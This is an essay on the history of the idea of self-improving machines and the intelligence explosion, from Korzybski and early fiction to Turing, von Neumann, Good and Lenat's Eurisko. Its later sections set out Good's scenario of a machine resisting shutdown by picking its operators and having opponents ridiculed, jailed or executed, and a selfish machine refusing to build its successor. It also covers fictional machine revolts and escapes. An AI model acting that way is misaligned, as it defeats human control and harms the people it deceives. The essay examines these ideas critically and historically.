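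In *Time-binding*, Kenyon says that each generation passes on information rather than knowledge. He defines knowledge as the ability to use information, which each generation has to learn for itself. Inherited information also includes mistakes, discredited theories and fiction, so a library can double in size without its readers knowing twice as much.

The time it takes to learn a field could slow the growth of knowledge or even stop it. Suppose researchers have 40 working years and need 10 of them to master their field, which leaves 30 for new work. If the time needed doubles with each generation, the next will have 20 years left, and the one after that will have none.

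People have ways around this. Teachers can explain old discoveries more simply than their discoverers did, which is how Condorcet's pupils could know more mathematics than Newton. Researchers can specialise, and anyone can use a metal spoon without knowing how to smelt metal. Kenyon's objection therefore does not rule out exponential growth, but it gives a reason why R might fall. Korzybski knew that people have to learn what they inherit, and wrote that a child left alone in the woods would grow up a savage, but he did not include the effort of learning in his formula.

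In his account, machines take over only physical work. He estimated that half the coal mined in 1906 could do as much physical work as 1.6 billion people, the world's population at the time. But he wrote that "we will always need" workers' brains. He did not suggest that machines might make discoveries, let alone design better machines.

### From better tools to better toolmakers

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in *Science and the Modern World* (1925) that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was "the invention of the method of invention". He meant that people had learned to organise the search for new technology, with trained professionals working through one difficulty after another. This adds to Korzybski's account the idea that people improve how they make discoveries as well as adding to the stock of them. But people would have to keep improving the method for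 the pace of discovery to keep rising.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report written at the Stanford Research Institute for the US Air Force, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) proposed a research programme to improve people's ability to solve problems by using computers. He argued that this ability depends on tools, language, methods and training as well as natural intelligence, and that researchers should redesign these four together.

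To show how much tools matter, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it, which was slower, less precise and more tiring. He suggested that if people had never had anything better to write with, they would have kept fewer records and worked out fewer complicated arguments, and civilisation would have developed differently. The demonstration shows that a bad tool slows writing, but his claim about civilisation is speculation.

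Engelbart expected computers to improve people's thinking in a loop, which he called *regenerative*. A computer that helped people store, rearrange and display their ideas would help them form better concepts. With better concepts, they could devise more powerful ways of using the computer, which would improve their thinking again. He thought that most people who imagined computers helping with thought had only a "one-pass improvement" in mind, in which someone gets a better tool and works faster.

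He recommended starting with computer programmers. Their performance is easier to measure than performance in most other demanding jobs, since a program either runs correctly or does not. More importantly, the researchers would need to write programs, so any tool that helped programmers would also speed up the research.

Engelbart wanted to divide the work between two groups once the first experiments had succeeded. One would make tools for the researchers in both groups, and he described it as "lifting itself by the bootstraps". The other would turn the results into systems for people outside the laboratory. The first such system would include tools for solving problems and tools for making more tools, so that users could extend it themselves.

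This is closer to improving the improver than anything in Korzybski. But Engelbart gave no growth rate and did not argue that each round would bring a larger gain than the last. He thought that the first stage of the research "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely", and saw no reason why the gains in mental effectiveness should not match those in travel since horses and sailing boats. Gains that large are possible even if each round brings less than the one before.

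Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Engelbart* that the computer mouse, which Engelbart's laboratory later invented, made people more productive but not much better at producing further gains, so the process did not take off. This is a judgment about one invention. Engelbart's first experiments would not have tested whether gains help people produce further gains. They were meant to find out whether redesigning people's tools and methods makes people more effective, and even a clear success would have shown only a single round of improvement.

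There is little sign that Engelbart got the idea from Korzybski. *Manhood of Humanity* reached its fourth printing by the end of 1923 but left little impression on the world, according to the anthropologist Ashley Montagu's *On Time-Binding and the Concept of Culture* (1953). Engelbart cites a later book by Korzybski, *Science and Sanity* (1933), for the view that language affects thought. The book also discusses time-binding, so he may have come across the idea there, but he does not mention it. His references also include a 1958 paper by I. J. Good on access to scientific information, which predates Good's article on the intelligence explosion by seven years.

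Engelbart imagined computers taking on some of the thinking. In a fictional demonstration in the report, a computer asks a researcher a series of questions and then writes a definition of the concept they have been discussing. The researchers call it "the Clerk" and consider it much less intelligent than any person they would hire. Elsewhere he suggests computers might one day make fairly sophisticated changes to programs automatically. But people still set the goals, judge the results and do the learning.

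The speed at which people can understand new things therefore limits the whole process. Engelbart wrote that "the human mind neither learns nor acts by large leaps" but by steps that each depend on earlier ones. Better tools can divide a hard problem into steps small enough for a person to take and make each step quicker, but a person still has to take them.

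## Machines that design better machines in early fiction and speculation

In Engelbart's plan, people had to understand each improvement before they could make the next. Decades earlier, fiction writers had imagined machines that avoided this limit by designing their own successors.

The English writer Samuel Butler came close to the idea in 1863, soon after reading Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper described in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), he observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he pointed out that machines already made nearly all new machines, and he could see "no limits to the results of accumulated improvements" over the generations. But in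 *Erewhon*, people do the work of improving the machines. In her essay "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879), the novelist George Eliot described machines that repair and reproduce themselves and evolve by natural selection. Butler complained that she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, though Taylor and Dorin think the truth is more complicated.

### Copying, learning and redesigning

Machines that copy themselves can multiply exponentially without getting any better. According to Taylor (2023), in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*, the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler proposed such machines in 1833. They would cast their own parts from moulds, and Etzler based his financial plans on their number growing tenfold each year. At that rate, one machine would become 10,000 equally capable machines in four years.

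Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, added learning to the idea. In *Ye Machine*, a paper for a Cambridge debating society in about 1867, he described a mechanical brain made of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels moved together, the band between them tightened, so the machine came to associate one thing with another. It could also learn from the good and bad results of its actions, and it might build others like itself. These would vary slightly by accident, and the ones best suited to their surroundings would last longest.

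Marshall's machines learn, reproduce and improve over generations, but none of them designs a better learner. Few people heard the paper at the time, and it was not published until 1994, so it probably did not influence later writers.

E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is about people who live underground and depend on a worldwide Machine for everything. A "mending apparatus" keeps the Machine in repair, and when the apparatus breaks down, the civilisation collapses. Forster mentions in passing that the Machine has evolved new parts, but the plot follows a self-reinforcing decline, in which the worse the mending apparatus works, the more faults it leaves, including faults in itself.

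In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word *robot* into English, robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but they need a secret formula to make the living material for their bodies. After a scientist gives some robots more human feelings, the robots revolt and kill nearly everyone. The last people hope to bargain with the formula, then discover that it no longer exists. People lose control of the robots without any intelligence explosion, and the robots that defeat them cannot make more robots, let alone better ones.

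In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), a work of serious speculation, the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, that would each house 20,000 or 30,000 people and build more globes. A "new and better globe" might grow inside an old one, as a crab grows a new shell. Bernal expected people to replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts, but he wanted them to keep control of the design. They would let artificial life evolve freely only in experiments.

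Bernal referred to a 1927 essay by the physicist L. L. Whyte, who thought that people would have to evolve higher intelligence rather than design it. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) reports that Whyte thought reaching the level of a mammal would take at least about a million years.

In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines design their own offspring. The American magazine *Weird Tales* published the story in three episodes, the first of which includes an address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, according to HiLobrow's *Radium-Age Robots*. Wright extends the accelerating technology of his day into the far future, until machines no longer need people to service them and humanity dies out. He suggests that only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented this.

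Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926) suggests why a machine might refuse to build a better successor, which would end the cycle of machines designing better machines. An artificial brain escapes from its inventor and builds giant machines to attack nearby towns. It gives them some intelligence but, having revolted itself, takes care not to make them powerful enough to do the same.

The American writer John W. Campbell centred the plot of *The Last Evolution* (1932) on machines that design better machines, and he returned to the idea in *The Machine* (1935). The table compares the two stories with four of the earlier works.

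| Work | Do machines reproduce? | Do they design better machines? | Does each round come faster? | What happens to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forster, *The Machine Stops* | No, but the Machine repairs itself | It evolves new parts, in passing | No | Their civilisation collapses with the Machine |
| Čapek, *R.U.R.* | Yes, with a human formula | No, a human scientist alters them | No | Robots kill all but one |
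| Wright, *Automata* | Yes | Yes | Progress accelerates over a very long time | They die out |
| Bernal, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* | Yes, as inhabited globes | No, people do the designing | Bernal makes no such claim | They partly become machines, or split into two species |
| Campbell, *The Last Evolution* | Yes | Yes | No, but each takes a day or less | Alien invaders kill them |
| Campbell, *The Machine* | No, the Machine improves itself | Yes | Yes | They become helpless, and the Machine leaves |

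Learning plays only a small part in most of these plots. It matters most in *The Last Evolution*, where new machines start with the memories of earlier ones, but even there the machines advance mainly by building new bodies and brains rather than by finding better ways to learn.

### The Last Evolution, step by step

*The Last Evolution* is set in 2538. Machines do all the productive work, and the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million. Most people play games, but a few still do science alongside the machines. The machines reason steadily and always reach the right answer eventually, though people sometimes reach it first by intuition.

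A hundred warships then arrive from another star. They carry a green ray that kills all life, including microbes, but leaves machines unharmed. The invaders, whom Campbell calls the Outsiders, do not suspect that the machines are intelligent. The machines destroy this first fleet but discover that nearly ten thousand more ships are a few days away.

While they discuss what to do, a machine named X-5638 figures out how the enemy's defensive screen works and builds one into its own body, making the parts from soil. "Already you have changed yourself," says Roal, a human scientist, who adds that people need thousands of years to do the same.

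The machines then work together for a day to build F-1, a machine with a new type of brain. Everything the science machines know fills less than a tenth of its memory. F-1 follows Roal's thoughts as he wonders why the two particles in a hydrogen atom never destroy each other. From this it works out how to get energy by annihilating matter, which people have failed to do for centuries.

F-1 uses the discovery to build F-2, a machine about half Roal's size, and burns out its own generators in the process. F-2 could repair F-1 but absorbs the metal instead, because "my type is better". F-2 then builds C-R-U-1, an even smaller machine that coordinates the others, and by dawn they have produced nearly ten thousand small warships.

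This is not enough to stop the Outsiders, who raise a new kind of screen during the battle, and 9,633 of their ships fly on to Earth. As the green rays approach, Roal tells his colleague Trest that evolution will continue after humanity ends, because a machine "overnight leaps ahead to new heights". He cites the energy source that F-1 found in one night. F-2 then discovers how to block the rays, but only in time to protect the two men, and everyone else dies.

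The survivors talk about a future machine made of pure force, and F-2 leaves to build what they have "hinted". It spends the rest of the day building a power plant nearly 500 feet high, which creates a glowing sphere about a foot across. F-2 tries and fails to read the sphere's mind. The sphere declares that beings made of matter are inefficient and attacks F-2, but the power plant destroys the sphere.

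F-2 tries again, and by sunrise it has made a golden sphere that doubles in size on its own. This one turns the enemy's flagship inside out without damaging it and orders the Outsiders home. Roal and Trest eventually die. After 125,000 years, many millions of energy beings live in the solar system, and F-2, the narrator, is the last of its kind.

The rounds of redesign are quick but do not keep getting quicker. F-1 takes a day, F-2 and C-R-U-1 follow in one night, and the energy beings take from one day until the next dawn. After these few enormous jumps, the process seems to end with the energy beings, since Campbell calls this the last evolution and describes no better type in the 125,000 years that follow.

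Humans also supply the starting ideas for both F-2 and the energy beings, so machines do all of the building in the story but only part of the inventing. F-2 admits this when it tells the two men that their "swift brains have leapt ahead of us".

F-2 and the first sphere are an early example of a machine losing control of its successor. F-2 cannot understand what it has made, and survives because it still commands something stronger. Campbell never explains what went wrong with the first sphere or what F-2 changed before it tried again.

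### The Machine

Campbell published *The Machine* under the name Don A. Stuart. On the planet Dwranl, a people much like humans build several thinking machines and give one the task of making a better thinking machine. It makes slow progress at first, but "as it improved itself, it advanced more and more rapidly". *The Last Evolution* doesn't describe self-improvement this explicitly. In *The Machine*, a single machine carries out the whole process, and each improvement helps it make the next one sooner.

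But this is only the background to a story about dependence. In the plot, as the blogger mporcius (2021) retells it from the original magazine, the makers command the Machine to improve people's lives, and it takes over the government and all the work. After many generations, people have become ignorant and worship it as a god. The Machine concludes that doing everything for them is not improving their lives and leaves so that they will have to look after themselves again.

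The Machine reaches Earth in the 1950s, makes the same mistake, and announces early in the twenty-second century that it is leaving again. In its farewell speech, it says that humanity will survive even if many individuals die. The food dispensers stop, the nights turn cold, and most people become violent, some of them turning to cannibalism. A minority who practised old skills as a hobby escape to an abandoned northern city and rebuild. A few generations later, their descendants move south to where food grows wild, stop working and begin worshipping the memory of the Machine.

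The Machine is never hostile, but people have lost control of it. It follows its original command according to its own idea of a better life, and nobody can overrule it while it governs or when it decides to leave. Its judgment is also poor, since leaving does not cure people of their dependence. A machine that people had slowly built to the same level, without self-improvement, could have made them just as helpless.

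One of the sequels, "Rebellion" (1935), has a similar loop with people instead of machines. Aliens have conquered Earth and bred humans for particular jobs. The human who manages the breeding secretly produces more inventive people and trains a successor cleverer than himself, who continues the work. Each round takes a human generation, however clever the people become, but within a few generations the humans are intelligent enough to work out the Machine's anti-gravity in about three years and drive the aliens out.

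Henry Hasse's "He Who Shrank" (1936) links machine self-improvement to a revolt. The narrator visits a planet that machines have taken from their inventors. He supposes that one machine "added unto itself—perhaps secretly", became highly intelligent, and then built others that it controlled.

### A loop without an argument

By 1932, writers had imagined machines improving machines over several rounds, and by 1935 they had imagined the process accelerating. The stories give readers no reason to think this would work, since Campbell, for example, simply decided that F-1 could build a better machine.

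Campbell also removed most of what might slow a real designer down. His machines turn soil and air into whatever parts they need, so they never wait for materials. They hardly test anything, and their discoveries do not become harder to make as the easy ones run out.

*The Last Evolution* comes closest to an argument when it contrasts a species, which needs thousands of years to change, with a machine, which can rebuild itself overnight. This is a good reason to expect redesign to be faster than natural selection, but not to expect the gains to continue or grow. An architect can redesign a house in a week, far faster than evolution changes how birds build nests, but houses do not improve at an ever faster rate.

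Taylor and Dorin write that the stories by Wright and Campbell "strongly foreshadow" later interest in runaway machine intelligence. There is much less evidence that the stories influenced later scientists than that they resemble later ideas. Butler has the best claim to having influenced them, since Alan Turing named *Erewhon* when he predicted in 1951 that machines would take control. Forster also acknowledged a debt to Butler, and Winston Churchill referred to *R.U.R.* in a 1931 essay about the future. NASA researchers named a space colony design after Bernal in 1975, but they were interested in his globes, not intelligent machines.

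*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* notes that Norbert Wiener taught Campbell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiener later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Any claim that Campbell got the idea of self-improving machines from Wiener, or that Wiener took anything from Campbell's stories, would be a guess.

The mathematician John von Neumann's later theory of self-reproducing machines also resembles the fiction, but the resemblance is not evidence that he had read it. His ideas may have reached the physicist Hannes Alfvén, whose Stockholm department he visited in 1954. Alfvén's novel *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) features a computer that reproduces itself. Taylor thinks the two may have discussed self-reproducing machines.

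I. J. Good remarked in his 1965 article that people seldom made his point about ultraintelligent machines outside science fiction. He evidently knew of such stories, but the remark does not show that he had read Campbell's.

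## Turing, von Neumann and Good: the argument takes its modern form

Between 1947 and 1970, a few scientists began to supply the argument that the fiction lacked. Alan Turing described how a machine might learn, and John von Neumann described how a machine might build something more complex than itself. I. J. Good then argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion.

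### Turing's child machine

In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing said he wanted "a machine that can learn from experience". A computer stores its instructions in the same memory as its data, so a program can change its own instructions. Turing thought this made learning possible, but he added that it was only a small step. The machine also needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

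In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 article on whether machines can think, Turing estimated that a program able to pass for a person in conversation might fill a billion binary digits. At his own pace of about a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write it, even if they never threw anything away. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, like a child's mind, and teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain contains "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

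The teacher would reward and punish the machine. It would become less likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat what had led to a reward. Turing thought this method would be slow on its own, so he also wanted the machine to follow instructions in a simple language. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching methods were too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

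Turing did not expect to find a good child machine on the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. The process should be faster than evolution, because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it.

In this plan the machine learns, but a human experimenter improves its ability to learn. Elsewhere in the article, Turing wrote that a machine might help to write its own programs and predict the effects of changing its own structure, so it would do part of the experimenter's job. He did not say that the process would speed up.

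His comparison of a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, comes closer to that idea. A neutron that enters the pile can split an atom, which releases more neutrons. In a small pile the reaction soon dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. Turing suggested that ideas behave similarly. In most human minds, one idea leads on average to less than one further idea, but in a few it can set off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" too, but did not claim to know.

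If each idea leads to 0.8 further ideas on average, one idea starts a chain that averages five ideas, including the first. If the average is 1.2, the tenth round brings about six new ideas and the hundredth about 83 million. The number of ideas grows even though the mind is not getting better at having them, since the average stays at 1.2. Even in the most inventive human minds, chains of ideas eventually end, which suggests that the average falls as a chain gets longer.

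Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave around 1951. He described a machine that would record and index its experiences, so it could look up what it did in similar situations and how well that worked. Later in its education, it would also record its own thoughts and create new kinds of index from patterns in the old ones. This is a form of learning to learn, because a better index makes later experiences more useful.

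lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes Turing's prediction that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing's reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he expected them to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. His reasons explain why machines might overtake people, but not why each improvement should make the next one easier.

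### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann studied how one machine could make another more complex than itself. Simple organisms have evolved into complex ones, even though experience with factories suggests that such an increase in complexity is impossible. A machine that cuts screws, for example, is far more complicated than a screw.

Von Neumann explained both facts with a threshold. In a 1948 lecture that lukeprog quotes, he suggested that automata (self-operating machines) below some minimum level of complexity can make only simpler automata, while those above it can reproduce themselves or make something more advanced. In December 1949, he told an audience at the University of Illinois that the process "can become explosive" above the threshold, with each automaton making others that are more complex and have greater potential than itself.

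He designed such a machine in three parts. A constructor reads a coded description and uses loose components to build whatever is described. A copier duplicates the description. A controller runs the other two parts and puts the duplicate into the new machine. If the description covers these three parts, the machine builds a copy of itself. If it also covers an extra device that the parent lacks, the offspring has that device and can pass it on.

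But someone or something has to supply the description of the extra device. A person could write it, or the machine could produce it through a copying error, like a mutation in a living thing. The constructor cannot choose a good description over a bad one. Von Neumann's design therefore answers the objection that machines can only make simpler machines, but it gives no reason to expect each generation to be more intelligent.

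lukeprog writes that von Neumann "came very close" to the idea of an intelligence explosion. That is generous, because von Neumann was discussing complexity, which he admitted he could not define exactly. His Illinois lectures also did not appear in print until 1966, the year after Good's paper.

The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch added learning to von Neumann's scheme in 1952. He observed that if the self-copying machine could learn, it could make other machines better adapted to its environment, but he did not add that those machines would be better at making machines.

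The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) argued that a machine that learns from its surroundings can eventually show "more design" than its designer put in. He treated intelligence as the ability to select the right option from many, and proposed an *intelligence amplifier*, a machine that could do most of the selecting if a person told it what would count as a solution. For example, someone who cannot work out a safe's combination can still tell when the safe opens, so a machine can find the combination by trying them all. Such an amplifier extends what its owner can do, but it does not design a better amplifier.

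In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, who had died the year before. They had discussed how technology was progressing ever faster and seemed to be approaching a "singularity", after which human life could not continue as people knew it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but points out that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, rather than the creation of a superhuman intellect.

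### Good's versions of 1959 and 1962

Good broke codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. They discussed intelligent machines there, according to Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to the talks Good gave, starting in 1962, that became his 1965 paper. But Good had published the idea by 1959, and in his own references he traces it to a book review he wrote in 1951.

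In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) discussed whether machines modelled on the brain could become intelligent. The report was based on a lecture at IBM in December 1958. One of its subjects was the *perceptron*, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed to recognise patterns without a detailed program for doing so.

Good defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. He called the method for making these changes a type II procedure, and he called improving that method "learning of type II". For example, a chess program might improve its play by using a rule to adjust it after each defeat. If the program also improved that rule, it would be doing type II learning. Good added "and so on", so the levels could continue upwards, as in Bateson's ladder. He guessed that successive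 layers of the brain's cortex might correspond to higher and higher types of learning.

The report also gives a reason why learning might slow down. Good adopted the biologist J. Z. Young's idea that young brains are flexible because many of their connections are random, and that learning uses up this randomness. If the same were true of machines, one that had learned a great deal would change less easily.

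Good believed that a machine could sometimes improve without outside help by rewarding itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences. To do this, it would need a test for whether one classification was better than another. Good could write down such a test for simple cases, such as separating points into clusters, but not for the general case. He thought the machine would also need at least a rough measure of simplicity, so that it could favour simple hypotheses.

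Later in the report, Good wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could put it to work "designing an even better machine", and an explosion would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

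In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the steps that might lead to such a machine. The short essay begins with Turing's 1950 article, so his influence on it is well documented. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, people could then probably build one with the potential of a human baby, and for a little more, one with the potential of a baby Isaac Newton or better. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical machine.

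Good said that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science, and by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had developed before. This is a much weaker claim than growth that keeps accelerating, because a field that advanced steadily at ten times the speed of any before it would qualify.

He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can become too large. He thought a ceiling was unlikely. If there was one, he hoped that people of exceptional genius could be bred who might find a way past it.

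An editor of the book that included the essay added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them.

### The 1965 paper as a whole

The famous argument takes up one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper more than fifty pages long. Most of the rest is about how memory and meaning might work in a brain, and how engineers might build something similar. Good called the work speculative and gave no design for the machine. He expected it to be designed only after "many people have talked big, and others have built small".

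Good first considered whether the machine would be worth the money. Simulating the neurons of a human brain at ten dollars each might cost about a hundred billion dollars. In 1962, B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

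Good started from an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". It could give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make people redundant.

Good believed the machine would probably contain a huge artificial neural network with millions of parts working at once. He suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters and receivers, and strengthening a connection by tuning its transmitter and receiver more closely to each other. The machine would learn from rewards and punishments, much as a child does. It would need to handle ordinary language well so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

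Good based his theory of how the machine would think on the work of the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed in 1949 that a thought corresponds to a *cell assembly*, a large group of neurons that are active together for up to about half a second. Good added smaller groups, *subassemblies*, which stay active for about ten seconds after the whole assembly has stopped and help to determine which assembly fires next.

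He gave the example of someone reciting the digits of pi. They cannot choose the next digit from the last one alone, because 5 is sometimes followed by 9 and sometimes by 3. But within the first 500 digits, the previous six could be enough to determine the next one, provided no sequence of six occurs twice. If each recent digit leaves a trace that fades at its own rate, the traces together can prompt the next digit.

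In this theory, two ideas are associated when their assemblies share subassemblies. The machine would learn by changing the strengths of its connections in small steps. A connection that had helped make a neuron fire would have a small chance of strengthening, and an unused one a small chance of weakening. Good kept these chances small because the machine would otherwise change too quickly to be useful.

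He compared remembering something to finding a document in a library from a list of index terms. If the clues are independent of one another, each adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the probability that a particular memory is the right one:

log P(memory, given the clues) = log P(memory) + information from clue 1 + information from clue 2 + …

If a name has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one someone wants, and two independent clues each make it 20 times as likely, together they raise the chance to 40%. Real clues often overlap, so the formula needs further terms for pairs, triples and larger groups. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains 450 million pairs. Good thought that the brain copes with this through subassemblies that several assemblies share, and that only a machine with millions of parts working in parallel could compete with the brain.

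The machine would also have to recognize connections it had never encountered. People can tell that "ferry" and "fare" belong together even if they have only heard of bus fares, because ferries and buses are both vehicles. Good explained this by supposing that related assemblies slightly activate one another until a new assembly forms for the whole group. He wrote that ensuring this happened was one of the most vital problems in designing the machine. This is a problem of transfer, and he had no experiment showing that his solution worked.

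Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but they did not. His guess about the method was more accurate, since today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel chips, though they do not use the radio links he suggested.

### Testing the argument

Laid out in full, the argument of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* runs as follows:

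1. People will build a machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design machines better than any human can.
4. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. Each new machine can do the same, and the improvements come quickly.
6. Machine intelligence therefore explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.
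7. If the first machine is docile enough to explain how to control it, people need never invent anything else.

Good did not state the fifth step, but the explosion depends on it. People can be left far behind even without an explosion, because an ultraintelligent machine is by definition far ahead of them.

His 1965 definition also requires more of the first machine, which must surpass everyone at everything. In 1962, a machine with the potential of a baby Newton might have been enough to start the process. The stricter requirement makes it easier to believe that the machine could design a better one, but harder to believe that people could build it in the first place.

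Designing machines is an intellectual activity, but it also requires experiments. Good himself wrote that finding the right design would take speculation, theory and experiment, and that the experiments would be "laborious and expensive". If each test takes a year, a brilliant designer may not be much faster than an ordinary one.

The first improvement is plausible, because a machine that is better at design than the people who built it should be able to build something better still, unless its design is already close to some limit. But Good compared the machine with "any man however clever", and thousands of people might have worked for decades to build it. A machine that outperforms each of them may not outperform all of them together. To do that, it might need many copies of itself, as well as their laboratories and budgets.

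The argument is weakest after that. Suppose human ability is 100 and people build a machine of ability 150. That machine builds one of ability 175, which builds one of 187.5, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better at design than any human and builds a machine better than itself, but none ever reaches 200.

Progress might not accelerate even if each machine were 50% more able than its maker. Suppose ability started at 100 points, and the first machine took a year to build, the second two years, the third four and so on. Ability would rise by 50 points in the first year but by only about 28 points a year while the third machine was being built. For an explosion to happen, the gains must stay large enough and the time between them must not grow too much.

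Good gave no argument for either of these in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers later repaired the argument by adding an explicit premise about how each improvement leads to the next.

### Learning and design

Good's route to the first ultraintelligent machine depends heavily on learning, but the explosion depends on design. His argument would apply to a machine that could not learn, provided it could design better machines, but not to a superb learner that could neither change its own construction nor build a successor. Type II learning could in principle drive an explosion by itself, with each improved method of learning helping to find the next, but Good did not use this idea in his 1965 argument.

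In the 1962 essay, Good connects learning and design by proposing that people teach the machine how it was built. This might help less than he hoped. He thought that engineers could copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and that a neural network could learn the meanings of words before anyone had solved the philosophical problems of meaning. If so, the machine's makers could teach it what its parts were, but not why they produced intelligence. Until the machine worked that out for itself, it could redesign them only by trial and error.

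*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* suggests another option, which is to make up for a lack of understanding by spending more on components. Good guessed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be no better than a carelessly designed one with ten trillion. If every component has the same price, the careless design's components would cost 10,000 times as much.

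Learning could also slow the process down. If each new machine needs a long education, machines cannot replace one another faster than they can be taught. A machine might teach its successor much more quickly than a person could, or pass on its memories directly, but Good did not estimate how long the education would take.

### Docility and the off switch

In every version, Good worried about control, but his proposals changed:

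| Year | What starts the explosion | How people might stay safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A machine good enough to design a better one | Give the machines the aim of serving people |
| 1962 | A baby Newton or better that has learned how it was built | Motivate the machines properly and put a single one under the United Nations |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Have a docile machine explain how to control it |
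| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | Watch its motivation and set up an association to study the dangers |

In 1962, Good proposed avoiding the risk of conflict between machines by having only one. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and presumably decide to join together. He also considered a selfish machine that refused to design its own replacement. People could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This would remove its reason to refuse, but it would also make a selfish machine more powerful, which would hardly make it safer.

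The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. It then calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes that people who quote the argument usually leave out both the opening sentence and this condition. The condition is also circular, because people could rely on the machine's instructions only if it were already honest and obedient, which is much of what the instructions would be meant to ensure.

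In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) again predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He now gave the dangers more than a brief qualification, calling for an association to deal with them. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

In the same paper, Good explained why people might be unable to switch the machine off. Turing had imagined in a 1951 radio talk that people could keep machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Good thought the machine could first recommend its own operators and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch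 the motivation of machines, as they should with politicians.

Even a machine that never improved itself might carry out this plan if people trusted its advice. But it would need to have the goal of staying switched on, and Good did not explain why it would have that goal.

In 1982, Good suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical. This is circular in the same way as his condition that the machine be docile. But in an unpublished autobiographical statement from 1998, he wrote that he now suspected the machine would lead to human extinction rather than survival, and that competition between countries would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over.

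## Programs built to improve their own learning

Good described machines that improve their own way of learning but never built one, and programmers began trying to in the late 1970s. Their programs differ in which parts of themselves they can change and in how those changes are judged. These two choices largely determine how far each program can improve.

### Eurisko

In 1976 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat finished AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. It followed *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, which suggested what to investigate and rated how interesting the results were. Starting from simple ideas about sets, it arrived at numbers and then prime numbers, but after that it found little of interest. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat put this down to AM's inability to discover new heuristics. Its rules suited the ideas it started with better than the fields it reached.

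His next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as another subject to explore. A rule could examine, alter or combine other rules. Each rule had a numerical rating, which rose when the rule led to something valuable.

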